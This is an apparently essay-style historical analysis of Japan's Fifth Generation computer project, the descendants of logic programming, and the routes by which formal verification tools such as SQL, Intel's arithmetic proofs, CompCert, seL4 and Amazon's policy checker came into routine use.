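A specialised computer has to stay ahead of ordinary ones, whose makers have far more customers to pay for improvements. In the 1980s ordinary processors became much faster with RISC designs, which use simple instructions that run quickly. Warren writes that by 1992 advanced RISC processors had matched, and perhaps overtaken, ICOT's single-processor PSI machines at running Prolog. Clark adds that good Prolog compilers ran on $5,000 workstations, which also came with the usual Unix tools. Machines built for Lisp, the main language of American AI research, had already failed for the same reason.

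The speed of ICOT's own processors quadrupled every three years, according to Kahaner. If ordinary processors improved at that rate, a special design that started out five times as fast would lose its lead in

$$3 \times \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 4} \approx 3.5 \text{ years},$$

unless its makers kept redesigning it. ICOT needed three years to get from the PSI-I to the PSI-II.

The parallel machines were in a better position, but Warren suspected that commercial multiprocessors could nearly match them if ICOT ported its software. Bibel conceded that general-purpose machines might be ahead for the moment, but he was convinced that machines dedicated to one style of programming would eventually matter, especially for logic. So far that has not happened for logic programming.

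Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) mentions a related criticism, that ICOT had naively tried to leapfrog RISC. When the project began, Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessors. They gained a little experience from building ICOT's machines, but Tick presumes that they could have learned as much from a more conventional design.

MITI offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. But the large KL1 programs needed a PSI or PIM machine, and ICOT had made only about 100 copies of the PSI-I, 300 of the PSI-II and six of the Multi-PSI. The Unix version was suitable only for learning the language. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, therefore doubted that many people would take up the offer. Clark complained that ICOT had not explained its methods well enough for outsiders to repeat its experiments, and he urged it to write proper manuals and find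 a "killer" application.

A two-year follow-on project, with a further 2.8 billion yen, finally moved KL1 to ordinary computers by producing KLIC, which translates KL1 into C. ICOT planned to release the first version for application programmers in September 1993, six months after the main project had ended, and a version for parallel Unix machines in 1994. Ueda's laboratory maintained KLIC until the early 2000s, then neglected it and revived it in 2016. Ueda found that it ran ten times as fast on one modern processor core as it had on ten cores twenty years before, a far larger gain than most special hardware could have provided.

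Gallaire, who had directed a European laboratory with similar aims, sympathised with ICOT, but he had hoped to see "actual use" of the technology by 1992, whether in real applications, in computer manufacturers' products or in other fields of computer science. He found little use in real applications and a few promising signs in other fields. The manufacturers disappointed him most, since they had lent ICOT its staff and built its machines. To show the value of logic programming, he suggested writing an ordinary program, such as a payroll package, and measuring how long it took to develop and maintain and what it cost to run. Warren also asked for comparisons with the best conventional methods. Without them, ICOT could show that its programs ran faster on more processors, but not whether they ran better than the alternatives, which a potential customer would want to know.

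### What the project promised, and what people heard

In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the newspaper that critics who had once called him too reckless were now complaining that he had not achieved such grand goals. Watkins reprints the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

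Some of those goals were never in the research plan. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project. They warned that the United States would be in deep trouble unless it responded, and predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s. That year Robinson joked to a Japanese audience that next time he might address them in Japanese with the help of a Fifth Generation computer.

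The American computer scientist John McCarthy was more careful in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He called parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that ten years would be enough to shift computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge, because that depended partly on scientific discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". Both of his forecasts proved correct.

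In 1992, Bibel separated the standards by which people judged the project. He thought it had reached all its core milestones when measured against the 1981 plan. He described its economic impact as "probably close to zero", which would make it a total failure by that standard, but he thought it was far too early to judge it that way. He did not think public expectations should concern a technical reviewer. He preferred to ask how the world would have differed without the project, and on that basis he called it an "outstanding success". Another evaluator, in a separate *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, also judged ICOT by its practical research plan instead of its wider vision.

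The project's grand goals were not invented by the press, though it is reasonable not to hold ICOT responsible for everything in the newspapers. MITI's planners had officially set out to develop computers "capable of knowledge information processing", a phrase that McCarthy found vague about what the machines would do. ICOT's short statement, *Aim of the Project*, uses similar language. Bibel says that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public took it for the final target. Warren describes the original plan as "broad and fuzzy" and says that it raised expectations the project could never have met. ICOT met its speed target, which was precise enough to check, but the knowledge-processing goal that justified the target was too vague to check.

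The praise also came largely from people sympathetic to the project. ICOT had invited logic programmers from abroad to a workshop on its achievements. Shapiro (1992), one of the guests, described the "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and urge two MITI officials to prolong ICOT's life. Bibel admitted that his judgement might be biased. These reports are most informative where the writers admit things against their own interests, as when Bibel concedes the lack of economic impact or Clark says that outsiders still considered ICOT's main claims unproven.

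Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought its best result was the people it trained, and that most foreign evaluators missed this. Companies lent most of the staff for about three years each. There they used electronic mail, worked with engineers from rival firms, published abroad and often earned doctorates. Several later moved between companies or became professors, which was unusual in a culture of lifetime employment. Tick calls his views unsubstantiated, but Warren, Clark and Bibel describe the same effect, and even the *New York Times* credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

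The arrangement was less good for research. Warren thought that constant turnover and a fixed ten-year plan kept ICOT from changing direction when it should have. Haridi and Sundström argued that borrowed staff and a deadline made it largely impossible for one project to maximize both its scientific and its industrial value. Bibel saw the unchanging goals as a strength, since only a finished machine could test the idea. ICOT was not completely rigid, since it replaced its main language within three years. But it never reconsidered its special hardware in the same way, and Warren thought it had spent too much of its effort on that hardware.

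Clark believed that without the project, Britain's Alvey programme and the European ESPRIT programme would have had much less money or would not have started at all. In the United States, fear of Japanese competition helped bring about the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. Most of this happened before ICOT had a parallel machine, so governments and companies were responding to the publicity as much as to any result.

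### The later life of logic programming

Several parts of logic programming are in regular use today on ordinary computers. They generally do a narrower job than Prolog and do it more reliably.

One of them is **constraint solving**. Plain Prolog treats `X + Y` as a pattern of symbols, so it can't work out X and Y from a pair of equations. Constraint logic programming adds solvers that can. ICOT's language CAL handled equations that are not linear, such as

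$$x^2 + y^2 = 25, \qquad x + y = 7.$$

It used a method called Gröbner bases, which turns a set of polynomial equations into an equivalent set that is easier to solve. Here, substituting $y = 7 - x$ gives $x^2 - 7x + 12 = 0$, so $x$ is 3 or 4. Gallaire noted that others had worked on constraints before ICOT, but that ICOT's system was one of very few to cover equations like these. Programmers now use constraint solvers to draw up timetables, staff rotas and factory schedules. Ueda also lists Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing such solvers, among the descendants of concurrent logic programming.

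**Datalog** keeps Prolog's facts and rules but forbids building new compound objects. This lets it avoid the endless loops. Suppose the electricity program has these rules for indirect supply:

```
reach(X, Z) :- feeds(X, Z).
reach(X, Z) :- reach(X, Y), feeds(Y, Z).
```

Prolog never finishes if asked for every answer, because the second rule always makes it start on another `reach` question. A Datalog system can work forwards from the facts. In the first round it derives that the substation reaches the hospital and that the plant reaches the substation, and in the second that the plant reaches the hospital. The third round produces nothing new, so the system stops. The process must end because $n$ names allow at most $n^2$ `reach` facts, or nine for the three names here. Programmers use Datalog and its relatives to analyse large programs. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, uses a language based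 on Datalog to look for security flaws in source code.

Answer set programming does the most to restore the search that KL1 left out. It grew out of work by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz in the late 1980s on what logic programs with negation mean. The programmer describes what counts as a solution, and a solver finds sets of facts that fit. For example, two repair crews that can each work days or nights have four possible rotas. If they must not work the same shift, the solver rules out two rotas and returns the other two. On larger problems, it records the cause of each dead end so that it can skip many combinations that would fail for the same reason. Spack, a tool that installs scientific software on supercomputers, uses an answer set solver to choose compatible package versions.

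Better search methods mattered more than parallel hardware for problems of this kind. ICOT had built a parallel theorem prover, MGTP, which Gallaire considered better than the state of the art, but he warned that parallelism could not solve every hard problem. If a search has ten options at each step, 256 processors can search at most $\log_{10} 256 \approx 2.4$ steps deeper in the same time. A method that rules out half the options at each step makes a twenty-step search about a million times smaller.

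The proof assistant Lean also uses a technique from logic programming. When a theorem applies to any number system with certain properties, Lean has to establish that the system being used has them. It searches declared facts and rules much as Prolog would, but it records its earlier queries so that it does not repeat them or get stuck in a loop.

Little of this came directly from ICOT. Datalog grew out of database research, and answer set programming out of research on reasoning with incomplete knowledge. ICOT's project gave logic programming money and attention, which probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Its clearest technical descendants are in parallel computing. Ueda quotes a message from Ian Foster, an American computer scientist who had worked on a similar language in London. Foster says that Swift, his language for coordinating large computations, is concurrent logic programming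 "in another guise".

The chair of the 2018 conference where Ueda spoke had grown up believing that the project was a great failure, and changed his mind after hearing an earlier talk by Ueda. Ueda himself is cautious about calling it either a success or a failure. He says a project this large has scientific, economic and human results, and that reducing them to one verdict is a "type error", like comparing a list with a number. Nobody can rerun history with a different plan either, and he considers even 25 years too short to judge the scientific ideas. One could excuse almost any project with that last argument, and it does not apply to the machines, whose commercial fate was clear by 1992.

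His practical lessons are more useful. GHC won agreement inside ICOT because it was simple, after a long list of attractive features had produced no results. He also learned that what a program computes should not depend on which processor does the work, and that concurrency and search are separate problems. From the revival of KLIC, he learned that old software can be worth maintaining because it is small and runs very fast on new machines.

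Ueda went on to design smaller languages. LMNtal, begun in 2002, describes computation as the rewriting of graphs. It later gained a tool, not planned at the outset, that checks every state a program can reach, up to about two billion states. HydLa, begun in 2008, describes physical systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. In one example, a ball starts at any height between 9 and 11, falls under gravity and loses half its speed at each bounce. Because the starting height is a range, as in a sound overapproximation, the model covers every case within it. Ueda still wonders whether programmers should need separate notations for a program, its data types and its specification.

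## Formal tools that reached routine use, and some that did not

While ICOT was building machines for its logic language, companies were already selling SQL, another logic-based language, which ran on ordinary computers. Programmers still use SQL to query most business databases. It grew out of Edgar Codd's relational model, which Ammann cites as the precedent for ARIA's common language.

### From Codd's paper to commercial SQL

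Codd, a mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, published the relational model in 1970. Databases of the time connected records with pointers, and every program had to follow those pointers. If someone rearranged the records, the programs broke. Codd proposed keeping the data in tables, which he treated as mathematical relations. Users would describe the answer they wanted, and the database would work out how to find it.

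Suppose a table called `feeds` lists the links in an electricity network, with a source and a target in each row. This SQL query asks what supplies the hospital through one intermediate point:

```
SELECT a.source
FROM feeds AS a JOIN feeds AS b ON a.target = b.source
WHERE b.target = 'hospital';
```

It returns the plant, as the Prolog program did, but doesn't specify the order of the steps. In a network of a million links, comparing every link with every other takes $10^{12}$ comparisons, while working backwards from the hospital may take a few lookups. The database can choose the quicker plan because the algebra of tables guarantees that both plans give the same answer. Codd also showed in 1972 that a short list of table operations can answer any question that can be written in his logical notation. These operations always finish on finite tables, while Prolog's search might never finish.

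IBM already sold a successful database of the older kind, and its researchers did not begin a full relational prototype until about 1974. Two of them, Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce, designed the language that became SQL. A start-up now called Oracle released its product in 1979, two years before IBM. SQL became an American standard in 1986. Codd complained that it departed from his theory, for example by letting a table contain the same row twice.

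Programmers benefit from the relational model's guarantee without proving anything themselves, though it doesn't rule out bugs in the database software or errors in the data. Getting from the paper to the standard took sixteen years, even with IBM's money, while ARIA has allowed about three and a half years for its own language.

### Proof instead of debugging

Proving programs correct had a much worse start. McCarthy (1985) recalls proposing in 1962 that programmers stop debugging and instead write proofs for a computer to check. Funders began paying for such projects in the late 1960s. More than twenty years later, as van Emden observed, the projects had had no impact on how people built software.

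The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted this in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argue that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians believe it only after colleagues have listened to it, refereed it, restated it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere. Even then, errors can survive for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists obtained contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but could not find a mistake in either. A third group's proof eventually supported the American result.

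They argue that a proof about a program gets no such scrutiny because it is long, shallow and dull. They imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification and conclude that "nobody is ever going to read it". People could accept it only on blind faith.

The rest of their case does not depend on readers:

- Somebody has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The French railways' payroll alone had more than 3,000 rates of pay.
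- Real programs change constantly, and a one-line change can have enormous effects. They saw no reason to expect the old proof to help with the new version.
- They thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, because formal proofs can be immensely long. If one existed, it would reject every large program, since every large program has faults.
- A programmer whose program passed would still not know how it behaved outside the limits of its specification. Overconfident designers might also remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors in a running program, because verified programs shouldn't have any.

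Communications of the ACM's *The Proof of Correctness Wars* reports that Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, called an early version of the paper "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Working programmers supported the paper, and one wrote to the journal that it was "marvelous, marvelous, marvelous". The dispute resumed in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer attacked verification and ten of its supporters called him "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous".

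### Reliable software without proofs, and a mandate that stalled

Software became more reliable even without formal proof, and *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) tries to explain why. In the 1970s, it seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code. One researcher could reliably attribute several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them were due to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses for cancer patients.

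Hoare credits design reviews, systematic testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. He admits that proof played only a small direct part, although its concepts helped programmers reason about their work. His admission is more convincing because he helped found the field.

He also explains why debugging works better than it should. He compares bugs to two populations of mosquitoes, a vicious kind that bites immediately and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Testing kills the vicious ones, and users can live comfortably with the others. This explanation doesn't hold when an attacker goes looking for the gentle ones.

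Britain's Ministry of Defence made formal methods compulsory for certain software embedded in military equipment. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, programmers used the methods grudgingly when they had to and otherwise ignored them. In the mid-2000s the ministry replaced the requirement with a standard that let contractors choose how to argue that a system was safe. The article also describes a study of Cleanroom, a development method that includes proofs of correctness. None of the programmers in the study could do the proofs, so the researchers substituted "rigorous inspections".

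These are one columnist's recollections and include no figures on costs or defects, so they are better evidence of the mandate's unpopularity than of its effect on safety. But there was a shortage of people who could do the work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Euclid also had few users.

### Intel after the division bug

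Chipmakers had a stronger motive to use formal tools than most software companies, because they can't send out a corrected chip over the internet. In 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The division circuit relied on a lookup table, and Intel said that a faulty script had left out five entries. A later examination of the circuitry, *Intel's $475 million error*, found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect, and traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Intel agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips and set aside $475 million.

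Tests could not have covered every case. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has $2^{160}$ possible inputs, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. Simulating a chip before it is made is also slow. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a full simulation of that processor ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished chip. All the simulation on a large server farm added up to a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

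Intel had been paying for academic research on verification since 1990. According to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary 2016), Intel formed its own research group in early 1995, just after the Pentium division bug. By 1998 the group had verified the complete floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, and Intel has used the method in production since 1999.

The method starts with symbolic simulation, in which engineers feed the circuit letters in place of zeros and ones. If the inputs of a small adding circuit are $p$ and $q$, the simulator returns formulas for its two outputs, which should be equivalent to

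$$\text{carry} = p \wedge q, \qquad \text{sum} = (p \wedge \neg q) \vee (\neg p \wedge q).$$

One run covers all four combinations of inputs. For a full-size multiplier the formulas would become unmanageable, so the engineers divide the circuit into stages, simulate each one, and prove that the stages fit together. In O'Leary's example, a circuit should compute $A \times B + C$. Its first stage splits $B$ into pieces $b_n$, the next multiplies $A$ by each piece, and the last stages add everything up. A theorem prover then confirms that

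$$\sum_n (A \times b_n)\,2^{kn} + C \;=\; A \times \sum_n b_n 2^{kn} + C \;=\; A \times B + C.$$

For the Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out its more than 2,700 basic operations. They dropped the large-scale random testing Intel normally relied on. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at a time, for a total of about twenty person-years. That is at most 2% of the labour for a new processor design, which typically occupied over 500 engineers for two to three years. Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than for any other cluster, and had to be fixed before the design was ready for sale. The project showed that proof could replace most of the testing without an obvious loss of quality, although the comparison between clusters isn't controlled because they do different jobs.

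Intel also based many of its later proofs on those for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary writes that the cost of verifying matters less than "the cost of re-verifying". By 2016 the specifications and scripts exceeded a million lines, and Intel applied the method to nearly all its processor and graphics arithmetic. IBM and AMD used similar approaches.

### A compiler and a kernel

Two academic projects showed that substantial software could also be proved correct. The first was CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy at INRIA, France's public computing research institute. A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct, which normally has to be assumed. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes how Leroy used the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, both to write the compiler and to prove that the machine code it produces behaves as the source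 program's meaning requires.

CompCert translates a program in more than ten passes. Each pass is proved to preserve the program's behaviour, so the whole chain preserves it too. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its usual level of optimisation.

In 2011, John Regehr's research group tested C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. The group found 325 bugs, including a few in parts of CompCert that the proof did not then cover. But after six processor-years of testing CompCert, it had found none of the "middle-end" errors that it found in every other compiler it tested. CompCert now supports almost all of the 2011 C standard and generates code for four families of processors. Companies can buy it for commercial use.

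The second project was the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel decides which programs may use which parts of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, paid for the work. Klein, Derrin and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code always follows its specification, which implies that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

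The first version of the seL4 kernel, built by the Trustworthy Systems group, had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long. By 2017, Fisher and colleagues counted about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 of proof. They estimated that design and programming took two person-years and the proof eleven, with another nine spent improving the tools. The verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for a related unverified kernel.

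Other projects were cheaper, though most produced research prototypes:

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 + 480,000 | 13 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 combined | 3 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 combined | under 5 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 + 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt sandbox checker | 100 + 10,000 | under 2 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 combined | 0.5 |

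Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took more effort to verify than CompCert partly because it is hard to specify what a correct kernel does. For a compiler, it is almost enough to say that the compiled program must preserve the meaning of the source program. The parts of a kernel also depend heavily on each other, so its proof does not divide neatly into independent pieces.

### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

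CompCert and seL4 helped persuade DARPA, the American military's research agency, to fund the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. By then it was clear that attackers were looking for bugs that rarely cause failures in ordinary use. More than 42% of the roughly 8,000 software vulnerabilities reported in 2012 had publicly available attack code. In 2015 two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to disable its transmission on a motorway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

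DARPA first had professional attackers try to hack the original vehicles, giving them six weeks, the source code and all the documentation. The attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and found serious weaknesses in every other vehicle, including the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

The defenders then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, largely in Ivory, a restricted language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would ignore any message without valid credentials and eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The attackers had another six weeks but could not break in by radio. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware.

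By the next phase, both aircraft ran seL4 on the computer that handled communications and planned the mission. The kernel divided that computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary Linux system with an unverified camera program. The attackers started with full administrator rights over the Linux compartment. They could wreck the camera program, but after six weeks they had neither escaped from the compartment nor disturbed the flight of either aircraft. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

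Later tests imitated a disloyal mechanic and a corrupt supplier. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a flight during which rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

Fisher, who had led the DARPA programme, wrote the 2017 account with two others connected to DARPA, so the attackers' report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), is a useful check. *The FRACTURE Project* also reports that the defenders achieved "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave its permitted zone because the specification did not capture what the designers wanted. Attackers could make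 a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its model of braking was poor. Many communication weaknesses survived because DARPA had excluded them from the start, and non-experts sometimes misused the tools and believed they had guarantees they lacked.

The isolation result is still impressive because the attackers started with far more access than a real intruder normally would. It is also the HACMS result most relevant to confining an untrusted program, although seL4 did not have to check whether the camera program's output was sensible.

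DARPA (2025) reports that the tools are now publicly available and have reached parts of government, the defence industry and commercial industry. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a later DARPA test in which the Army used formal methods to secure a light off-road vehicle. It also claims that HACMS "proved unequivocally" that the helicopter and quadcopter could be protected, a stronger claim than Draper Laboratory's findings support.

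### A billion questions a day

The most widely used form of proof relies on automatic solvers and requires almost no work from its users. SAT solvers, the simplest kind, search for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. SMT solvers can also handle whole numbers, text and lists.

These programs improved rapidly. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran the winners of the annual solver competitions from 2002 to 2011 on the same computer, so any gain in speed came entirely from better methods. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, while the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds, a 25-fold gain.

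Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had an unusual need for such tools because of its size. Its engineers found that one-in-a-million events happened every second, and they began checking designs with model checkers, which explore every state a design can reach. Amazon then applied SMT solvers to its customers' access policies, which determine who may read or change stored data. These policies can contain long lists of permissions and exceptions, and a mistake may expose private files to the whole internet.

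Amazon's tool, Zelkova, turns a policy into a logical formula and looks for a request $r$ that the policy allows but the customer wants to forbid:

$$\text{allowed}(r) \wedge \text{forbidden}(r).$$

If the solver finds a request that the policy wrongly allows, the customer has an example of the mistake. If it proves there are none, the policy is safe in that respect for every possible request. In 2022 Amazon reported a billion solver queries a day. Customers don't need to know logic, since they can just ask whether a folder is open to the public.

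Facebook also gave up some depth for convenience. Its analyser, Infer, checks each proposed change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, and programmers must address its findings before the change goes in. To run this fast, Infer looks for only a few kinds of error, such as memory that a program never releases.

### What machine checking changed

Omohundro thinks these successes came much later than necessary. He says the 1979 paper "set back computer science by decades" and blames the attitude behind it for today's buggy and insecure infrastructure. He singles out its advice that ease of verification should not dominate the design of programming languages.

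He has a point about language design. Ivory made whole classes of errors impossible by giving programmers less freedom, and the quadcopter's software would have been harder to verify if programmers had written it by hand in C. But the wider charge puts too much weight on one paper. Programmers were ignoring proofs before it appeared. In the 1970s researchers had barely begun to define real programming languages mathematically, proof software was at an early stage, and the computers and solvers that later made the work practical did not exist. The paper may well have discouraged students and funders, but nobody has measured how many, and Intel still paid for research once it had a reason to.

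De Millo and colleagues' argument about readers has held up least well. They assumed that a proof nobody reads can't justify confidence, but a proof assistant's checker goes through all 480,000 lines of proof about seL4. The social process continues, but people now argue about specifications, share libraries of lemmas and look for faults in checkers, which thousands of unrelated proofs test every day.

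Their prediction about change was also too pessimistic. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the seL4 team kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. Intel reran a selection of its proofs every night and all of them every week because its engineers kept altering the chip. Maintaining the proofs took work, but neither team had to start again after each change.

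The critics were more accurate about automation. Solvers could handle circuits and access policies, but people wrote the large proofs about CompCert and seL4 by hand, which is why those proofs took years. That began to change only when AI became able to write such proofs.

The objection about specifications has held up best, as the aircraft that left its permitted zone shows. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving Again*, still maintains that the correctness of real systems is "terribly complex" and that mathematical proof does not suit statements about it. Leslie Lamport, whose *Letter to the Editor* answered the original paper in 1979, credits it with excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions. He thinks it offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters. Intel, DARPA and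 Amazon all took a middle course, proving selected properties of selected parts and testing much of the rest.

Even specialists disagree about how necessary formal methods are. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) asked 130 prominent researchers and engineers in the field whether people could design trustworthy systems without them. About 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and 38% thought it was probably or definitely possible. Some of the split came from the wording, since respondents disagreed about what counts as trustworthy and some had simple systems in mind. The organisers also worried about who would do the work in future, because many universities were cutting back formal methods courses and companies were moving their experts to AI.

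## Which conditions separated the bets that paid off

The formal tools that reached routine use have several features in common, and these may explain why they succeeded where the Fifth Generation project failed. There are seven main candidates:

- The goal was narrow, and the project stated it in advance.
- Somebody was already paying for the failures that the tool would prevent.
- The tool ran on ordinary hardware and worked with existing code.
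- Partial results were useful early.
- The project gained from the general improvement of computers instead of racing against it.
- The underlying search became tractable, meaning that computers could finish it in a reasonable time on problems people cared about.
- The project could revise its goals.

In the table below, a bet paid off if people outside the project came to use its product routinely for the intended purpose. CompCert and seL4 count as partial successes because they have real users but small markets.

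| Bet | Narrow goal | Someone paying | Ordinary hardware, existing code | Early results | Gained from trend | Tractable search | Could revise | Paid off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational databases | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel's arithmetic proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's policy checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
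| Facebook's Infer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CompCert | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| seL4 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Program proving, 1960s–1980s | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Britain's defence mandate | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

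These are rough judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, relational databases ran on ordinary computers, but customers had to move their data into tables. The four clear successes have a "yes" in both the "gained from trend" and "tractable search" columns, and no other bet has a "yes" in either.

### Goals and customers

Intel's proofs are the best evidence for choosing a narrow goal, because everyone agrees what multiplication should produce. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) analysed interviews with 29 people who had worked on proofs about software. Eleven of them said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them.

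The relational model is the best evidence that a bet can pay off without a narrow goal. Codd proposed a way to store and query almost any kind of data, which was about as broad as ICOT's plan for a single language. But his proposal was precise, and that seems to be what matters. A property must be stated exactly before anyone can prove it, so verification requires a precise goal, while a narrow one only helps. Britain's defence mandate had neither a precise goal nor a narrow one, because it specified which methods contractors should use instead of which properties they should establish. Precision alone isn't enough, since ICOT met an exact speed target that customers had not asked for.

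A customer who already bears the losses from software failures can justify an enormous verification effort. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 250 person-years for verifying software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which is eight times its figure for seL4. Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 22 named the criticality of the software as a key test of whether verification is worthwhile.

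CompCert and seL4 had research funding instead of customers, so a project can produce a landmark proof without anyone losing money to failures. But in all four clear successes in routine use, someone was losing money to failures. It also matters whether the party that suffers from the errors is the one that works to prevent them. Intel, Amazon and Facebook each suffered from the errors and decided for themselves what to spend on preventing them. The British ministry suffered from the errors too, but its contractors had to do the proofs, and they did them grudgingly. I would call this condition close to necessary for routine use.

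### Existing code, early results and room to change

Several projects succeeded by writing new code instead of building on existing code. Fisher and colleagues list developing code and proof together, instead of verifying finished software, among the reasons formal methods became practical. But rewriting can leave features incomplete. The HACMS quadcopter ended its first phase with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code but only about 80% of its satellite-guided navigation working. Compatibility with existing code is therefore helpful but not necessary. Ordinary hardware looks much closer to necessary, since none of the six full or partial successes needed a special computer.

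Amazon provides the best evidence of early results. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes how Amazon's engineers used TLA+, a language for describing and checking designs, on more than ten large systems between 2011 and 2014. Engineers at every level learned it from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks. A later Amazon project verified and optimised digital signature code, which then ran 33% to 94% faster, depending on key size. A speed-up like this gives managers a reason to pay for proofs even if no errors are found.

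A bet can pay off without early results. Relational databases did, though nine years passed between Codd's paper and Oracle's first product. CompCert and seL4 also needed years of work before their main theorems were complete. Early results still help because they let outsiders find out whether a tool suits them while its designers can still change it. ICOT had a working machine within two years, but Shapiro complained that it developed its applications in an "artificial setup". He thought people who needed the applications should have built them, and proposed about 50 research grants of 10 million yen a year to bring in such users.

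The freedom to revise goals seems to have made little difference. Program-proving researchers could change direction whenever they liked, but for two decades this did them little good. ICOT made one major revision, from Prolog to KL1, which Warren considered a mistake. Abandoning the special hardware would probably have helped, but ICOT had committed to delivering machines. Flexibility seems useful mainly when researchers can learn from customers or early results what to change.

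### Hooker and the hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, and a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so a specialised design could be out of date before it repaid its cost.

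Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Progress came when researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

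This explains well what happened to ICOT's machines, and Hooker lists the project among those that built hardware for logic programming. But it doesn't explain what happened to logic programming itself. By 1992 Prolog ran well on the workstations people already had, and most programmers still didn't adopt it.

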